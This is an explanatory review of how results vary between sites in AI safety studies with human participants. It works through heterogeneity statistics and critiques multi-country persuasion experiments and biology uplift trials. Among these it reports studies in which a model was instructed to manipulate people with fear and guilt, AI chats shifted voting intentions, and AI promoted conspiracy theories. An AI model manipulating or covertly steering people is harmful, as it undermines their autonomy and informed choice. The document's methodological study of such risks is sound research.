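# Variation between sites in human-participant AI safety studies and red-teaming exercises

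## What a site is and how variation between sites is measured

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Some studies test models alone, for instance by asking them a fixed set of questions. Others need human participants because the harm depends on what a person does with the system. Developers and governments use both kinds of study when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

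Three kinds of study with human participants matter most here. An uplift study measures the effect of AI access on people's performance on a task, such as writing software or answering questions about laboratory work. A persuasion experiment measures how much AI-written messages or conversations with an AI change people's opinions or behaviour. A red-teaming exercise measures how often people succeed when they try to make an AI system produce harmful or forbidden output.

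Many of these studies are small, and they come from few places. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience running uplift studies. Fourteen of them worked at US institutions, and the 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. A result from a hundred people at one institution does not show whether another team in another country would have found the same thing. Researchers in medicine and psychology have dealt with this problem for decades, and AI researchers can borrow their terms and formulas.

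### Sites and separate studies

A site is an institution, team, laboratory or country sample that runs a shared protocol alongside others. Suppose three universities each recruit 100 students, set them the same biology tasks, and randomly give half of them the same AI model and the other half internet search only. The three universities are sites. If each university had written its own tasks and chosen its own model, there would be three separate studies of the same question, and their results would differ because of the study designs as well as the places.

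Sites in one study share a protocol, so if their results differ, the cause is more likely to be the participants, the staff or chance than the protocol. Results from separate studies can differ for any of these reasons or because the protocols differ, and the results alone don't show how much each contributed.

McShane, Tackett and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, have a useful term for the suspects. They call them "method factors": anything in the running of a study that is not directly part of the theory under test, from the way researchers measure the outcome down to the time of day. A shared protocol holds as many method factors still as it can. McShane and colleagues conclude that the variation left over is a lower bound on how much the effect really varies, since other reasonable protocols would have added variation of their own.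 (The bound applies to the true variation. An estimate from a handful of sites can still come out too high by luck.)

Exercises that are all called red-teaming can follow very different protocols. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, some with human attackers and some automated, and found thirteen dimensions on which the instructions differ. These include scope, which ranges from a single risk area to any bad behaviour, and the definition of harm, which may be long or missing altogether. The attackers range from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and they get between thirty minutes and two weeks. Two exercises may have almost nothing in common except the model they test, so it would be a mistake to treat them as two sites.

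### Outcome levels and treatment effects

The outcome level is how often or how strongly an outcome occurs at a site, whatever the treatment. The treatment effect is the difference in outcome between the treated and control groups at that site. People mix these up constantly, and a toy case shows why they shouldn't. Two sites run the same uplift study and record the share of participants who complete the task:

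| | Control group | Group with AI | Difference | Ratio of shares | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Site B | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Site B has much lower levels, perhaps because it recruited less experienced people or because its graders (the people or models that score whether an attempt succeeded) were stricter. But access to AI added 10 points at both sites. Randomization within each site puts similar people and the same graders on both sides of the comparison, so the effect need not differ between sites just because the levels do. Between-site heterogeneity, the main quantity of interest, means real differences in the treatment effect between sites, beyond those due to chance, so a gap in levels alone does not count.

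Nobody randomizes the sites themselves, though. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, gives the example of a treatment whose effect might differ between people born in Australia and those born in Egypt. One can estimate that difference without imagining any intervention on birthplace. Similarly, a larger effect in one country than in another describes the two samples but doesn't explain why the effects differ.

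Red-teaming exercises usually report levels. Their standard result is the attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as eliciting the unwanted behaviour. Paskov and colleagues note that red-teaming often lacks the controlled structure needed for a causal estimate. However, a team can estimate something like a treatment effect by attacking two models, or one model with and without a safeguard, under the same rules. The difference between the two rates can then be compared with the same difference at another site, even if the raw rates cannot be.

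Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing the raw rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities the two rates estimate must be worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate must be a good measurement of its own quantity. To define that quantity, a team has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, what conditions they work under, and how their attempts are combined into a rate. Suppose two teams with equally skilled attackers test the same model, and each attempt has a one in ten chance of working. If the first team counts single attempts, it will report about 10%. If the second makes ten independent attempts at each goal and counts the goal as reached if any of them works, it will report about 65%.

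The judge is another weak point. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a team's intended success criteria from the judge that applies them, which may be a person, another model or a crude keyword search. Conclusions about safety concern the criteria but are drawn from a reported rate that depends on the judge.

### The effect depends on the scale

In the toy case, the two sites have the same difference but different odds ratios. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At site A they rise from 0.67 to 1.00, a ratio of 1.50, and at site B they rise from 0.25 to 0.43, a ratio of 1.71. An analyst using differences would therefore find no heterogeneity in these data, while one using odds ratios would find some.

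If the odds ratio had instead been 1.50 at both sites, site B would have gone from 20% to only about 27%, and the difference would not have been the same at both sites. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's medical reviews, state the general rule that when the control groups' levels vary, equal odds ratios necessarily produce unequal differences, and vice versa. *Quantifying and reducing inequity in average treatment effect estimation* concludes that if baseline risk varies between groups, the effect must vary on at least one scale. The exception is a treatment with no effect at any site, which gives a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1 at every site.

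Researchers have not agreed on which scale is best. Deeks and colleagues report that ratios have on average been more consistent than differences across medical trials, and they generally recommend ratios for pooling. *Quantifying and reducing inequity in average treatment effect estimation* uses differences, which it treats as the most important scale for public health and policy. For a misuse study, the argument for differences seems stronger, because a regulator wants to know how many more people could complete the dangerous task. Choosing whichever scale makes the sites agree best is a poor strategy, and Deeks and colleagues advise against it in general. If a study reports the control group's level at each site, readers can convert between scales themselves.

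Scores on a continuous scale raise a similar problem. Researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation of the scores so that they can compare tests with different units. But suppose AI adds 5 marks at each of two sites, and participants' marks have a standard deviation of 10 at one and 15 at the other. The standardized effects are 0.50 and 0.33, and they differ only because the second site recruited a more mixed group.

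### The random-effects model

The usual model for results from several sites has two layers:

yⱼ = θⱼ + eⱼ, where the θⱼ have mean μ and standard deviation τ.

Here yⱼ is the observed effect at site j. The true effect there, θⱼ, is what the site would find with unlimited participants, and eⱼ is sampling error, with standard deviation σⱼ. The true effects have mean μ and standard deviation τ (tau), which is in the same units as the effect. If τ is zero, the observed effects differ between sites only because of sampling error. Most analysts assume that the true effects follow a normal distribution.

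Statisticians developed this model for meta-analysis, the pooling of results from separate studies. It also applies to sites if one treats each site as a small study. *Extending the I-squared statistic to describe treatment effect heterogeneity* applies a similar approach to the centres of a single randomized trial, where researchers seldom quantify heterogeneity. Multilevel models instead use individual participants' data to estimate variation within and between sites at the same time.

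In an invented example, five sites each test 100 people, half with AI and half without, and find effects of 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations, with a mean of 0.3. The sampling variance of a standardized effect is roughly 4/n for two equal groups totaling n people, so it is about 0.04 at each site.

The first statistic is Cochran's Q, which compares the spread of the results with the spread that chance would produce:

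Q = Σ wⱼ (yⱼ − ȳ)², with wⱼ = 1/σⱼ² and ȳ the average of the yⱼ under those weights.

To calculate Q, each site's squared distance from the weighted average is divided by that site's sampling variance, and the results are added up. If all k sites share one true effect, Q averages about k − 1. In the example, the squared distances sum to 0.20 and each site's sampling variance is 0.04, so Q is 0.20/0.04 = 5, against an expected 4. A chi-squared test gives P = 0.29, which is not clear evidence of variation between sites. The sites may still differ, because the test often misses real variation when sites are few or small.

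Tau comes from the excess of Q over its expected value. The simplest estimate, in the form that Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, give it, is

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwⱼ − Σwⱼ² / Σwⱼ),

with zero in place of any negative result. The weights here are all 25, so the denominator is 125 − 25 = 100 and τ² is 1/100. Tau is therefore 0.1 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, about two thirds of sites would have true effects within 0.1 of the mean.

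I² is the share of the observed variation in effects that is not sampling error:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or equivalently, for sites of equal size, τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Again a negative value becomes zero. Both versions give 20% here: 1/5 from the first, and 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) from the second.

The last quantity is the prediction interval, the range in which one would expect the true effect at a new, comparable site to lie. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed it because the mean alone misleads. They took eight trials of human albumin, a treatment for critically ill patients, whose results showed no heterogeneity, and then invented a set of 80 wildly inconsistent studies with exactly the same mean and standard error. A reader who saw only the mean and its confidence interval could not tell the two apart. The interval is

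M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²),

where M is the estimated mean, SE(M) its standard error, and t a multiplier from the t-distribution. The first term under the root is the spread of true effects, and the second is the uncertainty about where their centre lies.

In the example, SE(M) is 0.1 and t, with k − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, is 2.78. The confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.02 to 0.58, and the prediction interval from −0.09 to 0.69. AI therefore helps on average across these sites, but it could have no effect or do slight harm at a new one.

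The multiplier is chosen by convention. Deeks and colleagues use k − 1 degrees of freedom. Higgins and colleagues used k − 2, which would widen the example's interval to −0.15 to 0.75, but *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* finds no convincing theoretical basis for k − 2. The normality assumption is probably a bigger concern. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* points out that the whole interval depends on it.

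The interval applies only to a "comparable" site, meaning one where nothing known in advance suggests that the effect is likely to be larger or smaller. An interval from five groups of students therefore does not cover a site that recruits professional virologists. The interval also describes the true effect at the new site, and the effect observed in a new study will vary more widely because of sampling error. In the example, the observed effect at a sixth site with 100 people could be anywhere from about −0.38 to 0.98 without contradicting the first five.

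### Why I² is not a measure of size

It is tempting to read an I² of 20% as "the sites differ a little" and one of 80% as "the sites differ a lot". The formula does not support that reading. I² compares τ² with the sampling variance, and the sampling variance shrinks as sites recruit more people. With τ held at 0.1 standard deviations throughout:

| People per site | Sampling variance (4/n) | I² |
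|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 500 | 0.008 | 56% |
| 2,000 | 0.002 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 96% |

The true effects vary by the same amount in every row. The observed effects are closer together at 2,000 people per site than at 100 because they contain less noise, yet I² is four times as high. At sites of 100 people, an I² of 83% would require a τ of about 0.45, more than four times the τ that produces it at sites of 2,000.

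Rücker and colleagues used medical data to show that I² can rise even when the true variation between studies stays the same. They took 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, for which I² was 18.6%, and simulated more precise versions of each trial without changing the true variation. I² was 29.2% at 4 times the precision, 84.8% at 16 times, and 96.0% at 64 times. The estimates of τ² varied between 0.008 and 0.028, which they attributed to chance. They conclude that anyone deciding whether studies are similar enough to pool should look at τ and ask whether variation of that size matters in practice.

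A low I² can also hide variation that matters. Higgins and colleagues analysed 14 studies that compared people with eating disorders and healthy controls on a test of switching between tasks. I² was only 22%. The confidence interval for the mean difference, 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations, was entirely above zero, but the prediction interval ran from −0.01 to 0.74. Deeks and colleagues give rough bands for reading I², in which 30% to 60% "may represent moderate heterogeneity", but they warn that thresholds can mislead. In *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*, von Hippel (2015) calculated that I² is also biased when there are few studies.

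I² is still useful for comparing sets of studies with different effect measures, because it has no units. τ can be compared only across sets that share a standardized effect measure, as Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*. I² also indicates how far a single site's standard error understates the uncertainty about sites in general. If τ is again 0.1, allowing for variation between sites raises the standard error of a 100-person study only from 0.20 to 0.22, but raises that of a 2,000-person study from 0.045 to 0.11. The larger single-site study looks more trustworthy, but its standard error understates the uncertainty about results elsewhere by more.

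### Candidate sources of variation

If sites do differ, the cause could lie at any stage of the work:

| Source | What can differ between sites |
|---|---|
| People | Skill at the task, motivation, language, experience with AI |
| Materials | Tasks, translations, instructions, time limits |
| Control condition | Internet search, a static text or a human expert; how well staff keep AI away from the control group |
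| Model version | The model itself, its hidden instructions, its safety filters |
| Staff | Training, helpfulness, strictness about the rules |
| Graders | Human or model, and the threshold for success |
| Analysis | Exclusions, the effect scale, the statistical model |

The model version has no close counterpart in older fields. Paskov and colleagues note that a provider can change a model during a study without telling anyone, so two sites that follow the same protocol in different months may be testing different versions of the model.

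Holzmeister and colleagues sort the sources of variation into population, design and analysis. People belong to the first, the choice of statistical method to the last, and most of the rest to design. If the three kinds simply add up, then

τ² = τ²(population) + τ²(design) + τ²(analysis).

Each part is measured with a different kind of experiment. To isolate the population part, researchers run one design and one analysis on samples from different populations. To isolate the design part, they randomly assign people from a single population to different designs. To isolate the analysis part, they would ideally give independent analysts separate random portions of one dataset, but Holzmeister and colleagues knew of no study that had done so. In the closest existing studies, different analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data. A study with several sites and a shared protocol isolates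 the population part, provided the protocol keeps everything else the same.

τ also includes bias that differs between sites. Higgins and colleagues describe the effect that a study evaluates as the sum of an unbiased effect and a bias, and warn that the two are hard to separate in practice. At site A, 40% succeed without AI and 50% with it. If a quarter of its control group secretly used the AI, that group's success rate would rise to 42.5% and the site would report an effect of 7.5 points. Site B, where the control group did not use the AI, would report 10. The estimate of τ would include this difference, although AI helped people equally at both sites.

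## AI persuasion experiments run in more than one country

Most experiments on AI persuasion recruit people in a single country, usually the US or the UK. A few teams have run the same experiment, or a similar one, in several countries. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether AI's influence on people varies with place, but they are hard to interpret. The largest project compared outcome levels between countries but did not compare treatment effects. Another estimated an effect in each country, but the election, the date and the instructions to the AI also differed between countries. The only project that used an identical design in both of its countries measured what people think of AI campaigning and did not measure persuasion.

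### Manipulation in the UK, the US and India

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well Google's model Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three countries and three domains (policy, finance and health). The 10,101 participants included 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Participants considered a political proposal in the policy studies, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one in the finance studies, and chose between two invented food supplements in the health studies.

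Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then chatted with a model that had a hidden goal of pushing them toward one side and instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt (explicit steering). Another third chatted with a model that had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate (non-explicit steering). The rest, the control group, read flip cards whose arguments favoured one side. The instruction made manipulative tactics more common. They appeared in 30.3% of the model's policy messages under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, according to a model-based grader that performed poorly on borderline cases.

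The team recorded four outcomes:

- Strengthened belief applies to people who began neutral or on the side that the AI or the cards argued for. It counts those who moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale.
- Flipped belief applies to people who began on the other side, and counts those who crossed the midpoint.
- In-principle commitment means agreeing to a free action, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser.
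- Monetary commitment means giving up or risking part of a bonus payment.

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether the share of participants with each outcome in each domain was the same in India, the UK and the US. All 12 tests found a difference. India differed in 22 of its 24 pairwise comparisons with the UK and the US. They write that 9 of 14 comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference, but four outcomes in three domains can give only 12 such comparisons. Their appendix lists 12, of which 7 were not significant, which is also a little over half.

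They conclude that findings from one country need not hold in another. That may well be true, but these tests don't establish it. Each test combines the two AI groups and the control group, so it compares outcome levels. Levels can differ between two countries even if the AI has the same effect in each, as with sites A and B in the earlier toy case.

The test can also miss a real difference in the AI's effect. Suppose the share is 40% in every group in one country, but 20% with cards and 50% with AI in another. Only a third of participants read the cards, so the overall share is 40% in both countries. The test would find no difference between them, although the AI had no effect in the first country and added 30 points in the second. So the partial agreement between the UK and the US is not evidence that the AI was equally persuasive in both.

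Levels can differ between countries for reasons that have little to do with AI. Whether a belief counts as strengthened depends partly on where the person started, since someone who starts at 90 has to move only 5 points, while someone who starts at 55 has to move 22.5. The Indian participants were also more likely than the others to make both kinds of commitment in policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. The AI may have changed their behaviour but not their opinions, or they may have been readier to agree to requests in general, in which case the Indian control group would also have been more likely to make these commitments.

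Counts for each group within each country would settle this, but Akbulut and colleagues do not publish them. They give counts by group with the countries combined, and a chart by country with the groups combined. They write that they aim to release their data. In Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) offers the materials needed to rerun the studies but does not mention participants' answers.

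Even the full data would give an imprecise comparison between countries, because the sample of ten thousand is split across nine studies, three groups and two kinds of belief outcome. In the policy studies, about 56% of participants were eligible for the strengthened-belief outcome. If that share was similar in every country, India had about 190 eligible people in each group and the UK about 226. The margin of error would then be about 10 points for the effect of explicit steering in India, and about 14 points for the difference between the Indian and British effects. With all countries combined, the effect was only 9 points.

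### What changed along with the country

The team adapted its materials to each country, for the sensible reason that a debate about British railways would mean little to someone in India:

| | US | UK | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Public broadcasting, Medicaid work rules, police facial recognition | Private school tax, high-speed rail, police facial recognition | Farm subsidies, national minimum wage, gig workers' status |
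| Safe fund, good and bad year | +8%, −2% | +8%, −2% | +12%, −5% |
| Risky fund, good and bad year | +25%, −25% | +25%, −25% | +30%, −30% |
| Bonus in the policy task | $3 | £3 | ₹180 |

In the finance task, American and British participants could risk an extra bonus of $1 or £1. The bonus for Indian participants is ₹180 in the main text and ₹60 in the appendix. British and American participants read that they could lose half of the bonus, while Indian participants read that they could lose "part or all", although everyone loses half in the payout table. Participants were recruited through crowd-working platforms, and the acknowledgements credit a different group of people with collecting the Indian data.

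Comparisons between the UK and the US hint that task materials and stakes may have produced much of the difference between the two countries' results, though the evidence is only 12 comparisons of levels. In finance and health, where both countries appear to have had the same funds and supplements, 6 of 8 comparisons showed no significant difference. The two exceptions both concerned money, and a pound is worth more than a dollar. In policy, where only one of three topics matched, 1 of 4 comparisons showed no significant difference.

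Differences in materials cannot fully explain the Indian results, because the supplements seem to have been the same in all three countries and the Indian sample still differed from both others on all four health outcomes. Many other factors could have contributed, including the size of the bonus, the recruitment, and people's familiarity with supplements.

### How the control condition shapes the effect

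Akbulut and colleagues do report treatment effects by domain, with the countries combined. For strengthened belief under explicit steering, the odds ratio runs from 1.04 in health to 4.76 in finance. King accordingly describes the AI as least effective at manipulating people on health. Percentages calculated from the published counts suggest a different reading:

| Domain | Flip cards | Explicit steering | Difference | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
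|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 47% | 56% | 9 points | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
| Finance | 17% | 49% | 32 points | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Health | 58% | 59% | 1 point | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |

The share of people who strengthened their belief after talking to the AI was similar in the three domains, and highest in health. The cards' effect varied more. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the AI would have looked worse than the cards in finance.

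Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest that the health cards may have been more convincing because they were written as reviews by members of a focus group, while the finance cards gave analysts' views and the policy cards summarised search results. They also suggest that safety training made the model's conversations about health less engaging. Participants rated its knowledge at 3.32 out of 5 in health under explicit steering, against 4.21 in finance and 4.36 in policy. The rate at which beliefs flipped gives some support to both explanations, because it varied between domains for both the cards and the AI. The cards flipped the beliefs of 31% of eligible participants in policy, 35% in finance and 46% in health, while explicit steering flipped about 49%, 65% and 55%.

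Differences between the cards could also change the AI's measured effect from one country to another. The Indian participants read new cards about new policies and funds. If those cards were more persuasive than the British and American ones, the AI's measured effect in India would be smaller, even if Indian participants responded to the AI exactly as the others did.

### Three national elections

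*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports a treatment effect for each of three countries, which allows comparison between sites. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the experiments took place during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections. Participants chatted with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random. In the US, the conversation lasted about six minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

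One of the outcomes was the candidate people said they would vote for if the election were held that day. The effects below are in percentage points:

| Election | Candidate | Effect on vote choice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Harris | 3.06 | 1.75 to 4.37 |
| US | Trump | 2.22 | 1.01 to 3.42 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.43 | 5.06 to 11.79 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.81 | 6.74 to 12.87 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.48 | 4.54 to 14.41 |
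| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.25 | 2.21 to 10.30 |

Each effect compares people who heard the case for a candidate with people who heard the case for the rival, so the Harris figure includes both the votes the pro-Harris AI won for her and the votes the pro-Trump AI took away. An effect measured against neutral information or flip cards would probably be smaller, so these numbers are not comparable with those of Akbulut and colleagues.

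The estimates from the three countries are comparable, at least in what they measure. Subtracting one estimate from another and combining their standard errors shows how far chance could explain the gaps. The effect for Carney exceeds the effect for Harris by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.8 to 9.0), and the effect for Poilievre exceeds the effect for Trump by 7.6 (4.3 to 10.9). Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The Polish estimates are less precise. The effect for Trzaskowski exceeds the effect for Harris by 6.4 points (1.3 to 11.5), and the effect for Nawrocki exceeds the effect for Trump by 4.0 (−0.2 to 8.3). The Canadian and Polish effects do not clearly differ. Averaging across countries is a separate problem, and with only three countries, any estimate of τ, the spread of true effects, would be very uncertain.

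The countries do not rank the same way on every outcome. Lin and colleagues also asked how likely people were to vote at all. Among people who already supported the candidate the AI argued for, the US effects were 2.13 points for Harris supporters and 2.21 for Trump supporters, both clearly above zero. The Canadian effects were 0.45 and 1.55, and neither was significant. In Poland the effect was 4.40 for Trzaskowski supporters and a non-significant −2.04 for Nawrocki supporters. The intervals are wide, and in most of these groups at least half the supporters had already put their chance of voting at 100%, which left little room for an increase. Still, the turnout results alone give no reason to think that the AI had more influence in Canada than in the US.

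Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, mentions experiments in four countries. That count includes the UK, but the UK experiment comes from a companion paper and had its own protocol, so it is a separate study rather than a fourth site.

### Why the country cannot be separated from the rest

It would be natural to conclude that Americans are harder to persuade than Canadians. But the two experiments differ in several ways at once, and the gap between their effects is the sum of all of them:

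effect in Canada − effect in the US = difference due to the people + election + date + AI models and prompts + strategy

The experiments estimate only the sum on the left-hand side, not how much each term on the right contributes to it. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise without separating the terms. A multilevel model couldn't separate them either, because each country appears with only one election, one period and one set of prompts.

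Any of the terms could be large. By late 2024 nearly every American voter had a settled opinion of Donald Trump, which may have made that election unusually hard to influence. Lin and colleagues wrote separate prompts for each country, and their supplement assesses the AI models used in Canada and Poland separately from those used in the US. The AI's strategies also differed by country. In the US, the AI focused on either the candidates' policies or their personalities, and the estimates above average over both. In Canada, some participants talked to an AI instructed to avoid facts and evidence. The Polish experiment included that version and two others, one without personalised arguments and one without specific arguments. The Polish estimates above are for the standard strategy.

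The Canadian experiment shows how much one of these choices can matter. Barring facts and evidence cut the effect for Poilievre by 6.9 points (2.9 to 11.0), which leaves about 2.9. That is close to the 2.2 for Trump in the US. A single instruction thus changed the result within Canada by nearly as much as the whole gap between Poilievre and Trump. (The effect for Carney did not clearly depend on the instruction, so this is not a general rule.)

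The size of the shift also depends on the topic. Lin and colleagues ran another US experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic substances. Support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the AI argued for the measure, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. In the presidential experiment, Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Harris and Harris supporters a little over two toward Trump, as Smithsonian Magazine reports. These are shifts in strength of preference, not vote choice, so they should not be compared with the figures in the table. But American participants moved several times as far on the ballot measure as on the presidential race.

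*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it. Telling the AI to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theory, and the model GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote it. Studies in two countries could therefore report very different effects if they used different models or instructions, even if the populations were identical.

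### An identical design in the US and the UK

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, avoided most of these problems. They recruited 1,800 people in each country through the same platform, Prolific, and used the same questionnaire, treatments and outcome measures. The British data date from February 2026 and the American data from March. To address the problem of local topics, they asked each participant to name a political issue that mattered to them, so the instructions were the same in both countries while the issues suited each.

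Participants then read a description of a campaign that disagreed with them on this issue and wanted to talk. The descriptions varied at random in whether a human or an AI chatbot made contact and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. Participants rated the outreach from 1 to 7 without talking to a chatbot, so the results are evidence about whether people would accept AI campaigning, not whether it would change their minds.

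The table gives the mean of each outcome across all groups, which is an outcome level, and the effect of describing the contact as an AI instead of a human:

| Outcome | Mean, US | Mean, UK | Effect of AI, US | Effect of AI, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 3.58 | 3.80 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Threat to freedom | 3.61 | 3.81 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Acceptability | 3.63 | 3.59 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
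| Positive impact | 3.70 | 3.87 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Avoiding future campaigns | 4.51 | 4.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 4.38 | 4.53 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Four of the six means differ between the countries by 0.15 to 0.22 points, and each difference is more than three times its standard error. The kind of test Akbulut and colleagues used would have detected all four. But the effects of AI are similar in both countries. The largest gap is 0.13, for positive impact, with a margin of error of about 0.2. The effects of a stated aim to persuade are equally similar, with a largest gap of 0.14.

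The effects could still differ between the two countries. On several outcomes the data could not rule out a gap of about a third of a point, and most of the effects are between 0.2 and 0.6. The two countries also share a language, a recruitment platform and much of their political culture, so the result is weak evidence about countries such as India or Poland.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found one difference between the countries. They had predicted that people would object more strongly to persuasion when it came from an AI. Instead, on four of six outcomes in the UK, the combined negative effect of persuasion and AI was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. None of these interactions was significant in the US. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that persuasive campaigning is more normal in American politics, and that British respondents therefore object to it so strongly that using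 AI adds little to their objection.

That explanation may be premature. A significant result in one country and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the two countries differ significantly. The widest gap is again for positive impact, where the interaction was 0.39 in the UK and 0.08 in the US. The difference of 0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.70, so chance could account for it. The contrast is weaker still in one of Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's further analyses, which tested whether people who avoid political conversations are more willing to talk to an AI. The estimate was 0.15 in the UK, which was significant, and 0.10 in the US, which was not. They estimated their models separately for each country. A single model for both countries, with a term for the difference between them, would have tested the claim directly.

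### Other work across countries

Researchers can also vary the AI's stated nationality. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026), participants debated a controversial statement with either "DiscoveryAI" or "ZhengheAI", presented as models from the US and China. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the label made no difference to persuasion. This removes one possible reason for variation between countries, that people might resist a foreign model. It does not show whether people in different countries respond alike to the same model.

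A study can cover more countries, but small samples in each make it hard to compare them. The first study in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), which concerns trust and engagement, not persuasion, recruited 200 people in the US and 100 in each of nine other countries, using nine languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. An experiment that split 100 people into two equal groups would estimate a country's effect only to within about 0.4 standard deviations, which is too imprecise to detect most plausible differences between countries. The researchers also planned a Chinese sample but dropped it because China blocked access to the AI model.

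## Uplift and persuasion studies run separately by different teams

In February 2026, two teams published studies of how much AI helps novices with biology that could be misused. One team found no significant gain on its main outcome, and the other found a very large gain. Both tested models available in mid-2025, but almost everything else about the studies differed, so the gap does not measure how much uplift results vary between teams. Research on AI persuasion has the same problem on a larger scale. A recent meta-analysis pools seven studies that compare AI with human persuaders, and no two share a design.

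### Two biology studies

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks that model parts of producing a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

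*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and coding problems, with no laboratory work. The team came mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The abstract describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.

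| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Physical laboratory work | Questions and coding on a computer |
| Main outcome | Completing three core tasks | Accuracy of answers |
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 10 from mainly non-science backgrounds, 47 with science or engineering backgrounds |
| Assignment | Random, one condition per person | The 10 alternated between conditions; the 47 had one condition each |
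| Time allowed | 39 sessions of four hours | From 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Control condition | Internet, with AI tools blocked on devices and network | Internet, with instructions not to use AI |
| AI models | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models, safety classifiers off | Models from the same companies and others, safeguards on |
| Preparation | Four hours of training in AI use for everyone | Some participants had experience of testing or prompting AI models |

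Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The counts in the laboratory trial give an odds ratio of about 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 3.0. Testing the difference between this and the odds ratio of 4.16 gives a P value of about 0.02, though the calculation is crude with only nine completions. The table lists eight differences between the studies, and one comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

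Comparisons inside each study are more informative. In the laboratory trial, how helpful AI appeared depended heavily on the choice of outcome. On the cell culture task alone, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded (P = 0.059). Among people who met the attendance requirement, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025), although dropping people after randomization loses some of its protection against bias. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these the completion rate was higher in the AI group. A team that chose one of those steps as its main outcome might have published a more positive headline result from the same participants.

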